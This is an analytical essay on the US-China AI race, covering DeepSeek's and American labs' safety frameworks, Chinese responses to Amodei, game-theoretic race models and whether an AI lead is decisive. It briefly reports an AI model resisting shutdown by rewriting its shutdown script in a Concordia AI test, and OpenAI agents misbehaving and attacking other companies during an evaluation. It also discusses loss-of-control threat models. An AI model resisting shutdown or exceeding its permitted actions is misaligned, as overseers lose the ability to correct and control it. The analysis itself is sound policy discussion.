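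ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety analyses. The committee is drawn mostly from DeepSeek's own departments, including product and operations. The Future of Life Institute criticises American frameworks on similar grounds, and wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with numbers and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding their own safety advisers. The larger difference is that the American companies have been revising their frameworks for years, while DeepSeek's is a few days old and nobody knows whether it will ever delay a release.

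The approvals DeepSeek describes also come before release, but a loss of control could happen even earlier. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during an evaluation, and a rule about releasing weights would not have stopped them.

American state laws now impose clearer duties than Chinese law on developers of the most capable AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

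China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, found that the clause created no binding duties. Its *AI Safety in China #23* also notes that a Chinese standard for responding to AI emergencies barely covers risks from the most advanced systems. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has added deception and loss of control to its tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies are invited to submit models to the institute, which is much weaker than a legal duty to do so.

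Chinese research on the safety of frontier AI appears to be growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two monthly counts are weak evidence of a trend, and most of the research groups are at universities, so the papers do not show what companies do with the results. They do show that some researchers in China are working on the problem.

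### Political content and loss of control

China strictly regulates what chatbots may tell users. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the government before offering a chatbot to the public. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes research finding that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly contain political requirements, including in their safety sections. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and officials can use it to refer to political stability as easily as to the risk of an AI system resisting shutdown.

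These rules are therefore poor evidence that China cares about losing control of AI. A model could refuse every question about Tiananmen Square and still resist its operators. ChinaTechNews describes a Concordia AI test in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. That is worrying, but the result does not show whether an American model would have done better under the same conditions.

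Chinese officials have also shown concern about losing control of AI, not just about censorship. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely to arise soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about it in a framework that China's most influential AI standards body published in September 2025. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk in a speech in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* calls this his first known reference to losing control of AI, but says it is unclear whether he meant alignment as researchers understand it. By September 2026 China's AI regulator had also raised the risk, and the standards body had issued a third version of its framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety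 in China*.

The Party also has a selfish reason to be careful. It tolerates no rival centre of power, so it should not want an AI system that nobody controls. Hyams reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens Party rule and called for tighter control. A government that can stop a chatbot for political reasons could also stop a dangerous model, if it recognised the danger in time.

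Secrecy makes that less likely. In 2003 Chinese officials hid the extent of the SARS outbreak in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. An engineer in China who saw something alarming would take a much greater risk by going public than Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Secrecy is probably the best reason to expect worse safety in China, but it affects what happens after something goes wrong and gives little evidence of how well a laboratory trains its models.

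### Carefulness under competition

A laboratory's carefulness also depends on its competitors. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du describe two ways a careful developer can lose. If it slows down while others continue, it may fall behind. If it discloses a failure, everyone else can learn from it, but the developer suffers the consequences and may reveal its weaknesses to attackers. In formal models of AI races, competitors also cut back on safety.

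American companies have responded to this pressure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made pausing conditional on what competitors did. These companies lead the field, and pausing is even harder for a follower with fewer chips. But most of their closest competitors are American, so China may have had little to do with the change.

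DeepSeek's new policy makes the effect of competition unusually easy to follow, because DeepSeek grades its models against those other companies have already released. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model as good at hacking as the best closed American one. The model falls into the top tier, and DeepSeek may publish the weights only after documenting a sufficient margin of safety. If an American company then releases a stronger closed model, DeepSeek's model drops to the middle tier, although it is no less dangerous than before. Once somebody publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to the lowest tier and needs only the standard safety checks.

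This is partly reasonable, since publishing a weapon that everyone already has adds little danger. But it is also a version of the excuse that someone else will build it anyway. Faster American progress would lead DeepSeek to scrutinize a model of any given ability less, and a proponent of racing could then cite the reduced scrutiny as evidence of Chinese recklessness.

Some of the difference in carefulness between the two countries may come from their positions in the race. DeepSeek has far less compute than the American competitors it is trying to catch, which leaves it less for safety tests. But the argument for racing is about a future in which China leads. A Chinese laboratory with a comfortable lead might take more care than it does now, and an American laboratory trying to catch up might take less.

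Competition doesn't fully explain how careful a company is. Anthropic and xAI compete in the same market under much the same laws, yet their grades are far apart. Leading companies have also accepted delays despite the competition. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training in November to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. A defender of Amodei can fairly cite these delays, which probably reflect both a real commitment to safety and a lead large enough to let the companies wait.

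Neither the American nor the Chinese government has asked its companies to slow down. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", while Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". But the two governments agreed in September to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. If the worry is that Chinese developers are careless, such contacts could help directly, whereas nothing comparable would change the Party's values. American companies could share ways of detecting dangerous behaviour, and Chinese companies would have a selfish reason to use them.

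### What outsiders cannot see

The three leading American companies disclose more than the Chinese companies in the index, have more developed safety frameworks and allow more outside testing. American state laws also set clearer duties for the most dangerous systems. This comparison is limited, but it gives some reason to expect an American developer to notice a problem sooner than a Chinese one.

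Much less is known about how closely Chinese laboratories monitor agents during training, how many people there work on alignment, or whether a safety test has ever stopped a project. A secret government project would be even harder to judge, and it might not follow DeepSeek's policy. Two Republican committee chairs warn in a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That may be true, but METR was not confident that it could rule out hidden problems at Anthropic either, where it had far better access.

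The grades and laws can't confirm niplav's assumption that a Chinese victory would be twice as likely as an American one to end in extinction, because nobody knows how much a better safety framework reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The true difference could be larger, especially if Chinese laboratories hide their failures. It could also be close to zero if nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence and the more careful developer would fail too.

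## The objection that the rival can argue the same way

Either side can doubt that its rival will be careful. An official in Beijing who reads that OpenAI's agents attacked other companies could conclude that China must not let the Americans finish first, and could defend racing in almost the same words as Aschenbrenner. Critics object to the lesser-evil argument because both sides can make it, and their objection has a logical, a practical and a causal form.

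If a democracy may race because its rival is racing, the same reasoning permits the rival to race. Anyone who accepts the argument for the democracy but not for the rival has to point to a relevant difference between the two countries.

The practical form of the objection is that if both governments follow the principle, the result is a race that each says it regrets, even if one of them is entirely in the right.

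The causal form of the objection is a claim about how governments behave. Each side cites the other's racing to justify its own, so a government that races to meet a threat may be helping to create it. Unlike the logical form, the causal form needs evidence that the rival is reacting.

### The argument as Beijing might make it

Imagine a Chinese official who sincerely believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The official could argue as follows:

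1. Someone will build advanced AI soon. The heads of the American companies say so themselves.
2. If China holds back, the United States will be first. It is already ahead, and its president wants to keep it that way.
3. Being first brings a decisive advantage, which Americans openly hope to turn into military superiority.
4. An American victory would be much worse than a Chinese one. Washington would dictate to other countries, and its companies have already let their agents run wild.
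5. By racing, China can stay close enough that nobody can dictate to it. The Americans will race anyway, so this adds little danger.
6. No safer course is available. China has offered talks and global rules, and Washington has answered with export controls.

Therefore China may race, or even must.

Premises 1 and 3 are the same as in the American version. For premise 3, the official could quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", which sounds very different to a ruling Communist Party because the Soviet Union collapsed that year.

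Premise 2 is stronger in the Chinese version, because the official only has to predict that the United States will stay ahead. Americans have to predict that China, which has a fraction of their chips, would overtake them.

Premise 4 changes most in the rival's version of the argument. That version is weak if it compares how each government treats its own citizens, so the official would do better to compare how each treats foreigners. Each side already accuses the other of wanting to dominate. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "technological and supply chain dominance at America's expense". Nine months later, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power".

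Premise 5 would be hard to defend if China had to win, but the official only wants to avoid being dominated, much as Rotblat wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler. The claim about danger is more doubtful, because a rival close behind leaves the leader less time to slow down for safety. China's racing could therefore add a good deal of danger even if China never took the lead.

### How China answered Amodei's essay

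Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave Beijing an occasion to use some of this argument. In it, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down, but also asked the United States to keep chips and chip-making equipment from China. He believed these restrictions could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a reprint of a Chinese state-media report.

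The state-run newspaper Global Times replied the next day that the essay was "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The editorial also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

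On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). Guo sounded more conciliatory a day later, when he called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and said that no country or company can find effective solutions alone (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

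Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American technological hegemony. But the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. It was responding to American security agencies, which had accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

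That earlier statement is still the closest thing to the mirrored argument in an official Chinese text. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) translates it. The ministry says that Washington wants a world in which "only the US can win", which is a version of premise 4. It offers talks on equal terms and threatens countermeasures if the United States tries to contain Chinese companies, which comes close to premise 6. Neither this ministry nor the foreign ministry said that China must be first. A government would probably protest against export controls whatever it privately thought about superintelligence. These statements therefore show that Beijing could make the argument, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone there believes it.

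Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. But a government can want an agreement and still prepare for the talks to fail, and Amodei did make coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society, asked a better question: if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

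### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether two rivals can avoid a race depends partly on what each would gain by racing alone. The tables below use the model by Roussel and colleagues, converted to the scale from the comparison of the two dangers. A catastrophe scores 0, a win for one's own side 1, and a win for the rival 0.5. The countries are equally capable, so each has an even chance of winning if both race or both pause. A country that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. Whenever the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that its AI causes a catastrophe. Each cell gives country A's score first and country B's second.

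| Catastrophe risk of 15% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.79 |
| A races | 0.79, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.64 |

If B pauses, A scores 0.79 by racing and 0.75 by pausing. If B races, A scores 0.64 by racing and 0.53 by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and score 0.64, although both would have scored 0.75 if they had both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applies the idea to AI, and many people who say "if we don't build it, they will" seem to have something like it in mind.

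Now suppose that racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and nothing else changes.

| Catastrophe risk of 30% | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.47, 0.66 |
| A races | 0.66, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.53 |

A now does better to match whatever B does. Racing while B pauses would lower A's score from 0.75 to 0.66, but if B races, A still does better to race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Once each side trusts the other to pause, neither gains by racing. But two countries that distrust each other can stay in a race that neither wants, because neither gains by pausing alone.

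The risk of losing control has this effect because a country cannot impose it only on its rival. Unlike a prisoner who goes free by betraying his partner, a country that races alone is exposed to the danger it creates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a race that AI itself wins and all humanity loses. With the numbers used here, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 19%. Above about 47%, a country does better to pause even if its rival races. Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project took a similar position when discussing the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that it would be "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind.

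A greater danger also reduces the trust that restraint requires. At a 20% risk, a country should pause only if it is about 95% sure that its rival will pause. At a 30% risk, it needs to be only about 40% sure. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They put the dangers of racing much higher because they add the risks of war and a coup at home. In their example, mutual restraint scores 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. On those figures, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one in nine.

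Some people who favour racing are playing neither game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race with many rounds. In any single round, both players earn more if both are unsafe (2 each) than if both are safe (1 each), so they have nothing to regret. Game theorists call this Deadlock. But the danger accumulates over the whole race, and if it can reach about 13% or more, both players would do better to be safe throughout. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation. Trump, who says that the feared catastrophe will not happen, presumably sees the gains from each round but no accumulating danger. The practical form of the objection depends on regret, so it has no force against him.

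The two countries also differ in capability. Suppose A, the leader, would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and racing again carries a 15% risk. If B pauses, A scores 0.95 by pausing and 0.84 by racing, and if B races, A does about equally well either way. B, the follower, does better by racing whether A pauses or races. Roussel and colleagues call this kind of situation Subversion. So in this model the follower has a stronger reason to race than the leader does, which is awkward for Americans who say they have to race because they are ahead and want to stay there.

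### Parfit and self-defeating principles

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called principles that fail in this way "directly collectively self-defeating". If everyone successfully follows such a principle, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. In one of his examples, two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either his own child from one harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. If each saves his own child, both children suffer the greater harm.

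If the first table is right, "race to stop a worse rival from winning" is a principle of this kind. When each government follows it correctly, each scores 0.64 instead of 0.75 by its own standards.

Parfit thought that a principle can be self-defeating in this way without being refuted. His example was the theory that a rational person pursues his own interests, which is meant to guide individuals, not to produce good results for groups. A government that races only for national advantage can give the same defense. But Parfit thought that a moral principle should work when everyone follows it, so being self-defeating counts heavily against one. The objection is therefore more serious for Amodei, who says that a democratic victory would be better for people everywhere, than for someone who only wants America to dominate the future.

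Parfit proposed revising ordinary morality for such cases, so that each person does what would be best if everybody did it, at least when enough others will do the same. Under this revision, a country should pause AI development if its rival will pause too, but it need not pause alone.

### The better side and the worse side

The best reply to the objection is that the two sides are not morally equal, so a justification that both can offer may be true of only one. Walzer held that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill each other. McMahan rejects this in *Killing in War* (2009) because soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right to life. The invaders wrong them by killing them, even if the invaders sincerely believe in their cause and say that they too are defending their country.

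A proponent of racing can say the same about AI. The principle is "race if a rival that would use the power much worse is racing", not "race if your rival is racing", and at most one country in any pair can meet that condition. If the United States meets it, Americans can consistently claim a permission to race and deny it to China. The imaginary official's argument would then be valid but have a false fourth premise.

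This reply defeats the logic of the objection, but only if the claim about the rival is true. It also relies too heavily on the comparison with war. An invader has already wronged someone, whereas China does not wrong Americans by training a model, and the claim that it would misuse a victory is a prediction. Even the better side would have to take into account the risk to bystanders, such as the family in Peru.

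### Rules for people who may be mistaken

Each side believes it is the better one. Anthropic wrote in May 2026, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Officials in Beijing have their own reasons to think an American victory would be the greater evil. They can't both be right, so if both sincerely follow the rule "race if you are the better side", at least one is misapplying it.

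A sound principle has to guide people who may be mistaken, since they cannot tell when they are. McMahan accepts this about war. He thinks the morality of war favours the just side, but he wants the laws of war to treat both armies alike because nearly all soldiers think their cause is just, so both armies would use any extra permission reserved for the just side.

Americans still need not regard the question as a toss-up, because they have evidence about elections, courts and the press that a foreigner can check, which is better evidence than their own conviction. But ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs" about China. The comparison with religion may be unfair. A company accused of this could answer by saying what evidence about China would change its mind, which would also help readers distinguish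 its argument from the one an equally confident official could give in Beijing.

### How the other side reacts

Even if country A is right that its own victory would be better than B's, B may still respond to A's racing by racing too. The first table already uses A's values, scoring A's victory as twice as good as B's. By those scores, mutual restraint (0.75) is still better than mutual racing (0.64).

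In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad, so it builds. A Chinese planner with the same estimates, but with the countries reversed, would also build, so each side builds because the other might. If an agreement could bring each side's estimate that the other will build below 10%, both would have reason to stop.

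There is some evidence that American words and actions affect Chinese thinking. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds that Chinese commentators follow the Western debate closely, and that one wrote sympathetically about Amodei even while covering an essay that treats the Communist Party as a grave threat. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, argues in an article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that more American pressure on Chinese models would set off the reaction Washington fears most, in which Chinese developers move from catching up with American models to a different kind of contest.

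Even a sincere signal of restraint can be misread. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation that he helped to organise with American and Chinese participants. The Chinese team saw preparations for combat in what the American team meant as signals of restraint. One simulation proves little, and this one was about a military crisis, but a chip ban that Americans consider a safety measure could easily look like an attack to China.

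A defender of racing can fairly reply to the causal form that American restraint might change little, because China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017, years before Americans talked about racing to superintelligence. The lack of a Chinese crash programme also suggests that American racing has not provoked one so far. But this second point weakens premise 2 as well, since it is harder to argue that China forces America to race if China is not racing in response.

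### An offer of mutual restraint

The argument for racing can survive the fact that the rival can argue the same way. A real difference between the two sides would answer the logical form of the objection, and in a true prisoner's dilemma an offer of mutual restraint would fail unless somebody could enforce the agreement. However, the practical and causal forms of the objection still weaken premise 6, which says that no safer course exists. A government can't claim this if mutual restraint would be better for both sides and the government has never seriously offered it.

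People who use the lesser-evil argument have a particular reason to make the offer, because they admit that the danger is great. The greater the danger, the more likely it is that the race is a stag hunt, where an offer can work.

The rival would have to be able to accept the offer. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that an August post from Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the United States must first prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. This may be partly a bargaining position, but asking for equal rules is reasonable, and an offer is more believable from a country that already restrains its own companies.

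Amodei's rule for slowing down would not work as the basis of an agreement. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that American slowdowns should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If China followed the same rule, it could never slow down, because it has no lead. It would keep catching up, and the American slowdown would end once the United States lost its lead. The rule makes sense only as a way to limit American losses until there is an agreement.

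Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its word. Katzke and Futerman note that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough about compliance often reveal military secrets too. They think superintelligence would be easier to inspect than most weapons. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and a government could keep those data centres separate from its military computers so that inspectors learned little else. Inspection would become much harder if developers learned to train such systems at smaller or scattered sites.

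Because China is behind, it would probably want more than American restraint in return for joining a pause. In the unequal version of the model, where B would win only one time in ten, B does better by joining a pause only if it values a future led by A at about 0.79 or more. Washington could raise the value China places on an American-led future by promising not to use a lead to overturn China's government and by giving China a share of AI's benefits, while talk of an "eternal 1991" lowers it.

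China has been at least as vague about what it would give up. Its foreign ministry says it takes the risks seriously and wants a global framework under the United Nations, but its September replies offered no limit on how fast Chinese companies develop AI. If the United States proposed equal and verifiable limits and China refused them, the American case for racing would be stronger, because there would be some evidence that no safer course was available.

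## How racing changes the danger, and what winning would secure

Even if China refused equal and verifiable limits, the United States would have to show that racing removes more danger than it adds (premise 5). It would also have to show that coming first brings a decisive or lasting advantage (premise 3), because otherwise it would have little reason to accept any extra danger.

### A race in which teams can cut corners

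*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model that much of the later research on AI races cites. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, however careful the losers were.

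A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. An enmity of 1 means that a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster, and an enmity of 0 means that the team doesn't mind who wins safely. Someone who values a rival-led future at *a* has an enmity of 1 − *a*.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose also that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Both teams start with the same safety, *s*, and one considers lowering its own by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and each extra win is worth *s* to it on average. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster would be one percentage point more likely. The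 team therefore gains by lowering its safety whenever *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

With five teams, each wins only one time in five, so it loses less by making its AI more dangerous. All five settle at a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, no team gains by cutting corners, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The table shows the chance of disaster in these cases, calculated from the paper's formulas, and how it changes if the teams know more.

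| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by being careless. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

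These percentages depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions, and they are not forecasts. If capability mattered twice as much as in the example, two hostile teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would be completely safe. The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, which is too optimistic if nobody knows how to control superintelligence. It is too pessimistic for governments that can talk to each other, because its teams choose their level of safety only once and can't make agreements.

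The finding about information reverses when competitors can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is low enough, but if it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable and the firms can hold each other to a slower pace. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its competitor reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Since governments react to each other, this model is probably the better guide to whether a country should be open about its progress.

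It also matters whether the teams are countries or companies. Counting by country, the United States and China make two, but several American companies are also competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that an industry with fixed resources puts more of them into speed when it is more fragmented. So a government that frees its companies from rules in order to beat China may intensify a race at home. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is an argument for a single national project like the one the congressional commission wanted, though such a project would also give more power to fewer people.

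### What the case for racing takes for granted

Katzke and Futerman grant proponents of racing that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing makes it more likely that the AI escapes control, that a few people gain too much power at home, and that the great powers go to war.

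If superintelligence brought such an advantage, losing control of it would be worse, since it could overpower its own country's army too. Katzke and Futerman think losing control would also be more likely. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast improvement. Methods that control one generation of AI might then fail on the next, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

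This second step is plausible but less certain. A leader might pull away slowly, although Katzke and Futerman think other states would expect this and act. And if AI can improve that fast, it could also do so in a careful country. Racing adds to the danger mainly by leaving less time to prepare and by drawing people and compute away from safety research.

*Against racing to AGI* explains that the lost time matters because, if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Proponents of racing can reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that such models will soon do much of the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This is a good reason not to stop all development. But much safety research measures how dangerous a model is, and those measurements are useful only if the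 developer can stop when they show that the model is too dangerous. A developer determined not to lose a race may be unable to stop. Better AI also does little to speed up legislation or a treaty.

The same military power would make a coup at home easier. Katzke and Futerman say that a successful American project would probably undermine liberal democracy. The risk depends on whether one office controls the AI or several institutions share control. A race makes shared control harder to arrange because it rewards secrecy and quick decisions.

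These arguments show that racing is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than letting China go first, since a Chinese project could also lose control of its AI. To reject premise 5 on these grounds, a critic also has to show that American restraint would make China less likely to race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it would, but takes no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. Many proponents of racing believe China is almost certain to race regardless, so on this point the two sides disagree more about China than about AI.

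*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a country can race and lose. It would then have helped bring the danger forward and still suffered the outcome it feared. A proponent who argues that China is a close competitor has to take this possibility seriously, because the closer China is, the less certain an American victory is.

### Whether a lead of months would be decisive

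A decisive strategic advantage has to allow world domination. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) add that the leader must be able to keep its position indefinitely, and they doubt that this is possible against a country with nuclear weapons. The leader would have to make retaliation bearable, which might mean finding nearly every submarine and mobile launcher and shooting down the missiles launched from the rest. If it missed a few warheads, it could lose several cities.

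Proponents have described ways AI could bring such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. It also quotes a comparison between a state with superintelligence and the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. All of this is speculative, and the Aztec comparison assumes a huge difference in power.

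A lead of a few months might not be enough for one country to dominate another. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this with numbered levels of AI capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching any particular level first would not be decisive, and the leader would need to be many levels ahead.

Aschenbrenner answers that a short lead will be worth far more once AI speeds up research. His own figures allow a rough check. If AI fits a century of military progress into a decade, China's average lag of seven months would be worth about six years of ordinary progress. The coalition that won the Gulf War so easily had a lead of twenty to thirty years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two to three years would be equivalent to the coalition's. That is within Aschenbrenner's range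 of one to three years but much longer than the present lead.

The lead could grow if each generation of AI helped build the next. But people are most likely to lose control during such an intelligence explosion, and a government gains no strategic advantage from AI it can't control. The leader would also need time to turn new designs into weapons. *Against racing to AGI* cites work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that advances in AI are unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and even a superintelligence would need factories to make them.

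A rival could also steal the leading model. *Against racing to AGI* describes a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can withstand the best-funded state attackers. When the paper appeared in 2025, most AI companies were thought to be at level two or three.

A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal for some tasks, such as the attacks on Chrome in which the best American models often succeeded and Kimi K3 never did. A country with that kind of advantage could do serious damage before its rival caught up, but disarming a nuclear power is much harder than breaking into a browser.

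If a lead of a few months is not decisive, that is true for China as well as the United States. Doubts about premise 3 therefore weaken the case for racing by reducing both the value of an American victory and the danger of a Chinese one. A proponent can still argue that a lead brings economic and military benefits, but those benefits would justify accepting much less danger than preventing permanent world domination would.

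### After winning

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it built superintelligence a year before China. It could hack the Chinese programme, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival projects and then bomb them. It could share the technology with China in exchange for its cooperation. Or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China, now certain that superintelligence was possible, hurried to catch up.

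Gwern compares this to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow at once, which could in theory have preserved the monopoly. The United States was never going to attack, so the monopoly lasted four years. Gwern also rejects the idea that a government could ask its new AI for a plan, since the AI might have nothing to suggest except plans the government had already refused to carry out.

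A proponent who intends to disarm China cannot consistently count permanent safety from Chinese AI as a benefit of racing without also counting the war that might be needed to secure it. Such a war could kill millions of people, and attacking China would be a deliberate act of force, which is harder to justify than an accident with AI.

If the United States would not disarm China, racing would give it a head start rather than a permanent victory. A year's lead could still be useful, since it might be long enough to strengthen computer networks against attack, test ways of controlling superintelligence, or negotiate safety rules from a strong position, as Aschenbrenner suggests. Gwern's list understates these possibilities. But a year's lead is worth much less than preventing a permanent dictatorship, so a country should accept much less danger to get it.

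Another answer is Amodei's argument that each generation of AI helps to build the next. If the leader keeps pulling further ahead, it will not have to attack, because its rival will never catch up. But a rival that expected to keep falling behind might decide to act while it still could.

### Why a rival might strike first

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China or Russia expected American AI to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack before the AI was finished. It might use hackers, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited.

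They consider three ways the United States might avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to have time to be careful.

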